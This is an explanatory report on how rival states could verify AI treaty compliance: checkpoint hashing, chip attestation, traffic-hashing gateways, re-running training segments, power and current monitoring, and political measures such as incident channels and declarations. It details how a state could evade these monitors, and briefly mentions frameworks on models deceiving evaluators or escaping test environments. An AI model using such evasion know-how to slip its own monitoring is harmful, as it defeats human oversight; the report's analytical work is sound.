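Suppose a state declares a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the cap, on 100,000 H100s over 23 days. During the run, its engineers save 1,000 checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model), along with the code, the data and the random numbers the program used.

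The state puts each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The state sends the Verifier only the strings, which serve as a cryptographic commitment. The Verifier learns nothing useful about the model, but the state can no longer replace the record without the Verifier noticing.

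The state could commit to a record of a run that never happened, or to an accurate record of one run while conducting another, so the Verifier also needs evidence from the hardware.

### Signed statements from the chips

An attestation is a device's cryptographically signed statement about what hardware or software is running. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key inside the chip that the software can use to sign messages but the chip's owner cannot read. The chips in the example could issue a certificate for every job, linking each model to the code and data used to produce it. If the state could neither delete certificates nor switch the feature off, the certificates would also cover any secret work on those chips.

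Some AI chips already have a related feature called confidential computing. Two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have read, and only the result comes out. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of it. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests.

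These features may not withstand an attack by a government. The Prover has the chips in its own building, plenty of time and perhaps the help of an intelligence agency. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

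Rival states also distrust chips made by the other side. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. An American verifier would have little reason to believe a signed statement from a Huawei chip in a Chinese military data centre, and China would have similar doubts about statements from Nvidia chips.

The state has to agree to use suitable chips, leave the features on and hand over the certificates. Unless the chips are tamper-proof, it also has to let someone examine a random sample of them. A supplier could reduce the need for this consent by selling chips that slow down unless their licence is regularly renewed. The importing government would not have to sign a treaty, but it might refuse to buy chips that a foreign power can disable. One compromise is a licence that shows the Verifier which chips are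 in use without letting it turn them off.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

A Verifier could instead leave the AI chips alone and watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would handle outgoing traffic in three steps:

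1. A component called a warden overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as arbitrary numbers in the header. It releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
2. A processor hashes the contents.
3. The hashes go to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the contents and must produce them on request.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre, gives the Prover a copy of everything that goes to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes leave. To generate the warden's random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

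The Verifier can check a small random sample of records. If the Prover falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would give the Verifier a 96 per cent chance of catching it, by the same formula as for informants. That chance is the same however much traffic there is.

The gateway would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work itself. It would also leave a large gap through which results could escape. Because of rounding, an AI model's outputs can differ slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation, and a Prover could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable, which some developers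 have done, could close most of the gap.

By faking hardware failures, a state could leak only about a kilobit of data a day. That is too little to move a model out of the building but enough for a short message, so the state could keep a forbidden model inside and receive brief answers from it.

Taps between the chips would reveal more, because the chips constantly exchange data during training and a Verifier could compare that traffic with the declared run. To capture all of it, manufacturers would have to redesign networking parts that sit beside the AI chips or in the same package. The gateway is simpler, but it works only if someone monitors the building for other cables or radio links, and a state that refuses inspectors may object to that as well.

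### Re-running a sample of the training

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check training runs. Chips would regularly store a hash of the model they were working on, and developers would keep a full record of each run. A verifier would collect the hashes from a sample of chips, match them to the records and repeat parts of the training to see whether the records were genuine.

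In the example, the 1,000 checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments. Once the state has committed to the checkpoints, the two sides choose 30 segments by coin flip. For each segment, the Verifier's computers load its starting checkpoint, train it with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The 30 segments contain 3 per cent of the computation, so a cluster of 3,000 H100s could repeat them in 23 days.

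The sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one invented segment if the state invented 100, but only about a 26 per cent chance if it invented ten. Even an honest state's results will not match perfectly, because different chips round numbers differently, and any tolerance for this gives a state some room to falsify results. It may also be possible to construct a false record that passes the test. Researchers have developed further tests against this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists it as an open problem.

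Re-running provides good evidence about the work a state declared. If the state did much more training between two checkpoints than it admitted, the declared work would not reproduce the second checkpoint. But the state could report its training accurately up to 8 × 10^25 operations, declare the model finished and continue training it in secret the next month, and every declared segment would still pass.

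### Checking whether the power adds up

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter can limit how much undeclared work a state could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how tight that limit is. The total energy is

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy that each kind uses per operation, and E₀ is overhead such as the power an idle chip draws. The meter measures only E.

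The energy per operation depends on the clock speed and even on the numbers that the chip multiplies. A state could therefore do its declared work in the cheapest way, let the Verifier assume that it used a more expensive one, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the chip's capacity, the most it could hide is the smaller of

[h(r_max − r_min) + e₀] / r_h and (1 − h)γ

The first expression is the limit set by energy and the second is the limit set by time. h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and e₀ is the uncertainty about overhead, spread over the chip's capacity. γ is how much faster the chip runs the hidden work because of the number format that work uses.

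On an Nvidia A100 chip, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and the least energy-intensive hidden operations used 0.51. The uncertainty in overhead was about 0.13, and γ was 2 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, when h is 0.42, both expressions come to about 1.16, so the meter could not rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in its declared format. This is an upper limit, but in a test the researchers hid 0.41 of capacity.

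The limit improves as the Verifier learns or assumes more. The last column below applies the same percentages to a site with 100,000 H100s.

| What the Verifier has | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Time for that work to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and a check of the declared number format | At most 1.16 | 10 days |
| It also re-runs the declared work and knows the clock speed | 0.34 | 34 days |
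| It also assumes that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 5 months |
| It also rules out the lowest overhead, that of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 | 6 months |

The improvement in the third row is large because the least demanding hidden operations only multiply zeros, which is useless. But re-running the work barely helps without a reliable reading of the clock speed, and no method for getting one is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, so the times in the table are only a rough illustration.

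A meter can also help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

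They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the others. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth trained only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between stretches of ordinary use, and was detected 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

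*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need examples of cheating. It records the work that an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

However, the operator could corrupt the original recording. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The Verifier would therefore have to watch the recording being made, which is hard to arrange without a visit. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a weather simulation rather than training.

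A government that will not allow probes inside its servers might accept a slower meter where the power enters the building. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and this cycle is visible in a site's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector that follows the cycle as its speed drifts. With two or more readings a second, it recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

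The best disguise found, varying the work in each cycle, evaded up to 73 per cent of five-minute checks but only 13 per cent of day-long checks. It also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. All the power data came from simulations, most of which included nothing between the chips and the meter, such as large batteries, that might smooth out the cycle. The detector also reacts to other work with a similar rhythm.

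### A data centre that neither side controls

Re-running a segment requires the model, code and data in readable form. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Neither side could read the data the other brought in.

The Verifier would worry that the computers might approve a forged record, while the Prover would worry that they might leak its model. For a similar facility, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the Verifier supply the computers and protect them from tampering. The Prover would control the space around them, search people on their way out, block radio signals and limit how much information leaves. Very little can leak through an output that is only a yes or a no.

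Meters and taps must be in the Prover's own data centre, where each side could suspect the other of altering them. They could agree on one simple, published design. The Prover would scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for hidden transmitters. The Verifier would put them in enclosures that reveal tampering and have someone check a sample later. Harack and colleagues add that the parties could jointly make the devices in an older chip factory, since a meter does not need the latest technology.

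A Verifier that distrusts the Prover's chips could ask the Prover to convert its program to run on the Verifier's own hardware. Simulating the Prover's chips in software instead would cost roughly 10,000 times as much as using them.

With all this in place, the state's declared run would go through the following steps:

1. During the 23 days, the state sends the Verifier a hash of every checkpoint, while meters and taps record activity at the site.
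2. After the run, the two sides draw random numbers together to select 30 segments.
3. The state brings the files for those segments to the neutral data centre. Computers there hash them again and compare the strings with the ones from the first step.
4. The computers repeat the 30 segments, calculate the size of the run and carry out any tests of the finished model that the treaty requires.
5. They add up all the work that the state declared for the site and compare it with the power readings.
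6. The committee learns whether the evidence fits the declaration, contradicts it or is unusable for a technical reason.

If the check succeeds, the run very probably took place much as the state described it, below the cap, and the site did no more hidden work than the meters could miss. At a margin of 0.34, a hidden run could exceed 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The committee would therefore have to repeat the check and consider whether the margins from several months could add up to one forbidden run.

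Harack and colleagues wanted schemes that would work even under four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work. The assumption about algorithms already looks realistic, given how little computing Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models.

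Their schemes still depend on consent, because the parties must inspect all the relevant hardware and monitor it continuously afterwards. The neutral data centre would reduce what inspectors learn, but inspections would still be necessary. Building data centres in containers, which they suggest for further research, may suit a closed military better. Foreign inspectors could examine a container at a neutral place before the army moved it to a secret base, though the army would still have to accept monitoring devices inside it.

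### What was ready in 2026

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres. They thought simple devices outside the chip might take only months to develop, but new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. The trials of 2026 are encouraging but small, and none of them involved two governments or a working AI data centre.

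| Method | Evidence so far | What the Prover must still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from chips | Confidential computing is on the market; its security against a government is doubtful | Use of suitable chips and checks for tampering |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | A design and a slow software simulation; nobody has built the device | Devices on every outside link and monitoring of the building |
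| Re-running samples | Known protocols, with open problems about forged records | Detailed records and a trusted place to re-run them |
| Power accounting | Measurements on single A100 chips | Meters, knowledge of the clock speed and re-running |
| Recognising training from current | Two trials on one H200 | Probes in the servers and probably continuous monitoring on site |
| Recognising training from a site's power | Simulations | One meter where the power enters |

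Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. Equipping the world's data centres would be a much bigger job, because one sensor per AI chip would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test verification methods before a treaty needs them. This would be a good start, though it would mainly provide experience with finding chips and identifying their users.

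### A state that refuses devices too

A government that keeps inspectors out because it is cheating will probably refuse meters as well. If it accepts them, it can do its forbidden work on chips that no meter covers. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the requirement that verification cover all computing capacity above the threshold at which a violation becomes possible. Even if perfect devices monitored all 400,000 of a state's declared chips, the state could break the cap within a year using another 10,000 in a hidden building.

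Devices do make this kind of cheating more expensive, because a state would have to buy, house and power a separate set of chips instead of borrowing its largest commercial cluster for a few weeks. Other states could detect those chips through satellite images, sales records or informants.

Monitoring devices could also help honest states that have good reasons to keep foreigners out, because a device that reports a violation and little else would ease the transparency-security trade-off. Refusing a device could therefore be stronger evidence of a violation than refusing a visit. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of compliant states and 10 per cent of violators would admit inspectors. A violator would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to refuse as a compliant state. If 80 per cent of compliant states and 20 per cent of violators would accept a sealed meter, a violator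 would be four times as likely to refuse it. This argument works only if the meter is harmless. Researchers have used magnetic signals from AI chips to reconstruct the design of the models running on them, so a government could reasonably object to a fast probe beside its best chips, though it would have less reason to object to a slow meter at the edge of the site.

A treaty could partly solve this by making the devices compulsory, so that refusing them would be a breach. Suppliers could also require them as a condition of sale. But if a state makes its own chips and has never agreed to any device, the Verifier has to rely on evidence gathered from outside.

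### Human control of military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said in an interview that they shared the position that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

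The written statements after the talks did not mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they must still decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

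Even with clear definitions, most of the methods above would help little. They are meant to detect computation on thousands of chips over several months, but the software that selects a target may run on one small computer inside a drone. For a demonstration, a crew could also install a version that waits for human approval, then replace it minutes later.

A chip in the weapon could sign a statement identifying the program it was running. To interpret that statement, the Verifier would need to know what the program does, which could expose how the weapon finds its targets and how to deceive it. Sending these statements by radio during a war might also reveal the weapon's position. A neutral data centre could test the program without showing it to the rival, but the test would not prove that every weapon in the field used the same version.

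Human involvement is also difficult to measure. An electronic log can show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer made a real decision. If an officer approved 100 targets in ten minutes, an average of six seconds each, the log would still contain 100 human approvals. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

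The armed forces could commit to hashed logs that record the time between each recommendation and its approval, then open a random sample after a crisis so that others could see any implausibly fast approvals. But the armed forces would choose which systems kept such logs, and would have little reason to open any that showed a mistake.

The politics are also difficult. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the time, Trump said of America's lead in AI that he was "not looking to open it up". Harack and colleagues expected the verifiability of rules on AI weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years of serious work. Until then, each government can watch the other's exercises and its conduct in a crisis, but a fully automatic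 strike may look the same from abroad as one that an officer approved in six seconds.

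## Declarations, notifications and invited testing

A government that refuses both inspectors and meters may still publish its safety rules, list its largest data centres, warn a rival about an accident or invite foreign scientists to test a model. Because the government decides what to include, these disclosures cannot prove that it left nothing out. But outsiders can check some of them against satellite images or sales records, so a government that lies in those risks being caught.

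### Published rules and declared sites

Publishing domestic rules places almost no extra burden on a government, because its companies have to know them anyway. A committee can learn from them which risks the government recognises and which developers it regulates, but not whether anyone enforces the rules. A government could pass strict binding rules and then give the regulator no staff. The committee also has to separate law from advice. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes a Chinese framework that explicitly mentions models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments and improving themselves. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to continuing access.

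A declaration of large data centres would be more useful, especially if it gave each site's location, power, and number and type of chips. The chip type would be the most valuable detail, since satellites can find a large site but not identify its chips. A committee could compare the declared chips with suppliers' records and ask about any difference. But it could not assume the list was complete, because a reluctant government might list only the sites its companies had already advertised.

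Training runs are harder to check. Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every run above a set amount of computation and carry it out only with monitoring. Daley thinks both countries might want this if they expected AI development to continue and doubted that a small lead would bring a lasting monopoly. They would also have to care more about avoiding an emergency response to a surprise than about secrecy.

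If a state refuses monitoring, a declaration of its training runs can't show whether the list is complete. Suppose a state with 400,000 H100-equivalents declares five training runs of 10^26 operations each in a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, its chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations a year, so the declared runs account for a tenth of the total. The rest may have gone to customers' requests, experiments or an undeclared sixth run. The declaration still provides a dated statement that an informant or a leaked document could later contradict.

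### Notice of exercises and missile launches

European and North American governments have given one another notice of large military exercises since the 1970s, so that nobody mistakes manoeuvres for an attack. The current rules are in the Vienna Document, which members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It is politically but not legally binding. Members exchange data on their forces every year and give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops. They must also invite observers if an exercise has at least 13,000 troops. Each member accepts up to three inspections a year and must answer questions about unusual military activity within 48 hours.

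Much of the notification and observation required by the Vienna Document was routine for years, but Russia found ways around the rules. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that their exercise Zapad would involve about 12,700 troops, just under the number that requires observers. Many Western estimates were several times higher. The document also exempts exercises from the 42 days' notice if the troops taking part aren't told in advance. Russia held a series of very large exercises of this kind, including one with some 150,000 troops as it was seizing Crimea in February 2014.

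On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the question procedure to ask Russia about the forces massing near its border. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline to answer, and it invaded on 24 February. American intelligence had already given public warnings, but the missed deadline was a breach on a known date, which any member could point out without revealing its own intelligence.

The Hague Code of Conduct covers ballistic missiles and has no inspections. Since 2002 more than 140 states have joined. They promise to describe their missile and space-launch programmes once a year and to give notice of each launch, including the type of rocket, the launch area, the direction and the planned time. China, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel have not joined. In 2008 Russia stopped sending launch notices under the code, complaining that the United States was not sending any, which shows that a reciprocal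 exchange can break down even when no state has hidden a missile.

China has nevertheless exchanged launch notices with Russia under a bilateral agreement since 2009. A government that rejects a multilateral code may still agree to notify a single rival of launches if it fears that rival's missiles.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had informed Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

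Launch notices are easier to check than declarations of training runs because early-warning satellites can detect a missile's exhaust, which lets a few governments tell when a launch went unannounced. No satellite can detect an unannounced training run this way, so evasions like those under the Vienna Document would probably be more common with AI. Developers could split a run into stages that each stayed under the threshold, and a government could claim an exemption for urgent military work.

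The Vienna Document's two thresholds would be worth copying. It requires notice of military exercises from 9,000 troops and observation from 13,000, so other governments could at least see that a declared figure of 12,700 was close to the higher limit. An AI agreement could require notice of training runs from 10^25 operations and outside testing from 10^26, counting all computation used on a model over its lifetime. A cluster of declared runs just under the higher threshold would give the committee reason to ask questions.

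### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

Reporting an AI incident is more awkward for a government than listing buildings, because it has to admit that something went wrong. It may still want to report the incident when silence is dangerous. A 2024 article in Lawfare described a hypothetical case in which American drones lose contact with their swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington might urgently want the Chinese armed forces to know that whatever the drones did was unintended.

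*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (July 2026), a set of recommendations, also covers stolen models and AI-run attacks on infrastructure in several countries. It finds the existing lines, such as the Beijing-Washington hotline and the Defense Telephone Link, lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks being staffed by general diplomats and National Security Council officials rather than by institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models.

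On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The Chinese state news agency mentioned only discussions about AI. The proposal reportedly left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

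Both governments confirmed the agreement after their presidents met in Washington later that week. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House described the channel in nearly the same words, but with its preferred term "super intelligence". Neither text defined which incidents were serious enough to report or what a notice had to contain. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the summit as one page long and light on details.

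The channel had made little visible progress by early December:

| Date in 2026 | What was publicly known |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and expected to exchange ways of testing models before release |
| Mid-November | The mechanism was not yet operational; communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials |
| 17 November | No public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert |
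| 19 November | The presidents met in Shenzhen; the Chinese account mentioned AI safety risks but no channel |
| 27 November | Planned date of the next AI dialogue |
| Early December | Neither side had announced whether the channel was operating |

Bessent's remarks are in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The mid-November status comes from a Reuters report that VOA summarised. The questions about staffing come from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese account of Shenzhen is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American government had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026)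 gave the date of the November dialogue.

Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's MI6, called in a speech on 5 December for crisis hotlines between the West and China, according to Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* also covered the speech and noted that Washington and Beijing had not announced whether their own channel was working.

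Even a working notification channel would give a committee rather little information at first. Without a public definition of an incident, nobody could call a missing notice a breach. Third countries would not see the messages, so a multilateral committee would need at least a yearly count of the notices each side sent and answered. A government could raise its count by promptly reporting trivial faults while keeping quiet about serious ones.

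A committee could partly check how fully a government reports incidents by looking at those that caused damage abroad. Suppose that over two years, ten serious incidents in one country affected foreigners, and its government reported four. It would have reported 40 per cent of the incidents that others would have discovered anyway. Its rate for purely domestic incidents would probably be lower, since those are easier to hide.

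Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body around such a channel. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They think it has lasted because its meetings are regular and narrow in subject, and both sides find them useful. The officers met again in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how the two militaries had followed their rules for encounters that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

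The maritime talks have also failed when relations were at their worst. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel used only for emergencies might be suspended too. Keeping the alert line separate from the regular meetings would help, because a government could then cancel the meetings without cutting the line.

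### "AI safety in parallel"

Governments can share test methods without admitting an accident or revealing a model. Such sharing is central to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the two countries probably can't agree on binding limits now, but that each can still reduce the risks of its own AI because doing so serves its security. In the meantime, they can exchange warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control.

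Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel", which is meant to make both countries' systems safer and to let each know what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will tend to assume it has none, which gives them a reason to drop their own. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. But if Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, a long technical conversation will often show whether they have thought about it and started building safeguards.

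Talks with a state's experts are reasonable evidence of competence, which is hard to fake in front of specialists, but much weaker evidence of compliance. A government that plans a secret programme also needs to understand the dangers, and its experts could discuss them very well. A committee could infer from such talks that the state was able to follow a safety norm, but not that it did.

Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why the approach is easy to start. Each side does only what it would have done anyway, so neither makes a promise that needs verifying. That works as long as self-interest favours caution. If a safety test would delay a model by three months while a rival was two months behind, a government might decide that its security required skipping the test. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and that governments would then need to adapt quickly.

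Sheehan also warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser American export controls, because a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession won't maintain them properly. The way the talks are organised makes that advice hard to follow. China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, also chaired the AI talks.

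### Sharing tests, testing together and inviting visitors

Some test methods are dangerous to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national-security secrets, or let the rival commit sabotage, such as by hiding a back door in shared software. Tests for nuclear or biological knowledge are especially sensitive because a good question may reveal what weapons experts consider important.

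Sheehan would look for techniques that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing details of the weapons. They judge research on verification and common protocols to be among the more suitable areas for rivals to collaborate on. A government that wanted only the appearance of cooperation could hand over tests it had already published or stopped using.

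In joint testing, foreign specialists examine the model itself. The American and British AI safety institutes have done this, but their countries are allies. A committee could learn how one version of a model behaved under particular tests, but not whether the developer later released the same version or whether the state had a stronger model elsewhere. The host could, for example, submit a version that refuses dangerous requests and give its armed forces one that does not. A hash of the tested model would let others check later whether a released copy was identical, although it would not help them detect a model that was never submitted.

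Visits by invitation can reveal the most, because visitors see equipment and talk to staff. But the host chooses the place, the date and often the guests. In May 2018 North Korea invited foreign journalists, but no nuclear experts, to watch it blow up the tunnels at its test site. The journalists could confirm explosions at the entrances but not how much of the tunnels survived. In 2022 satellite images showed North Korea restoring access to one of them.

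Invitations work better when the observers are qualified and can ask to go elsewhere. In March 2014 Ukraine invited military observers under the Vienna Document, and 30 states sent 56 people. Armed men turned them back each time they tried to enter Crimea. The observers learned little about the forces there, but they gave their governments a first-hand account of who had been refused entry, where and when.

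The table lists the six measures roughly in order of how much they reveal, although a detailed incident report could reveal more than a carefully staged visit.

| Measure | What the state discloses | What a committee may infer | What it may not infer | How the state could comply emptily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing domestic rules | Laws, guidance and penalties | Which risks and developers the government regulates | That anyone enforces the rules | Strict rules without staff, or with an exemption for state projects |
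| Declaring data centres and training runs | Sites, power, chips; dates and sizes of runs | Whether the declared sites fit outside evidence | That no other site or run exists | List only well-known sites; keep runs just under the threshold |
| Notifying incidents | What failed, when and with what effects | That the state admits this incident, and how quickly it gave notice | That silence means nothing happened | Report trivial faults and hide serious ones |
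| Sharing test methods | How its experts look for dangerous abilities | That they understand the risk | That they apply the tests to every model | Share published or outdated tests |
| Joint testing | The behaviour of one model | How that version performed | That the state uses the same version, or has no stronger one | Submit a weak or specially prepared model |
| Visits by invitation | A site, its equipment and some staff | What was there on that day | What was there before, or is elsewhere | Choose an unimportant site and unqualified guests |

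### Domestic oversight as evidence abroad

Some information about a country's AI industry is available because domestic law requires companies to disclose it. Foreign governments can then read documents that the companies wrote mainly for regulators and customers at home.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them only 72 hours to report. The incident reports go to state officials, so foreigners will see much less of them than of the frameworks. But a company that publishes a false account of its precautions, unlike a diplomat who gives one, risks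 penalties in its own country.

The federal government relies more on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, which they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for evaluating frontier models, is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but Asia Society notes that they may decline.

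Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration.

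China gives its regulators more power but publishes less of what they find. Before launching a generative AI service for the public, a company may have to file it with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Regulators can inspect the company's training data and algorithms. But Zhao told The Indian Express that current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing presence inside laboratories during development. The rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, and may not apply if it only releases a model for download.

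In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could use verification to support shared safety commitments. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has American and Chinese contributors, on 24 November. Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. Domestic regulators and auditors are an obvious starting point for oversight-based verification, since they already exist and using them doesn't require foreigners to enter a laboratory. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

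The American and Chinese rules, like the international declarations of 2026, mostly regulate companies, so an auditor would not see a model that an army or intelligence agency trained on its own chips.

### Why believe another state's auditor?

A foreign government learns of a violation through domestic oversight only if the auditor finds it and reports it, and the auditor's government passes the report on. If each of these three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the violation becomes known abroad about half the time. A government that ordered the violation will almost certainly not pass the report on, so a clean audit is very weak evidence of compliance.

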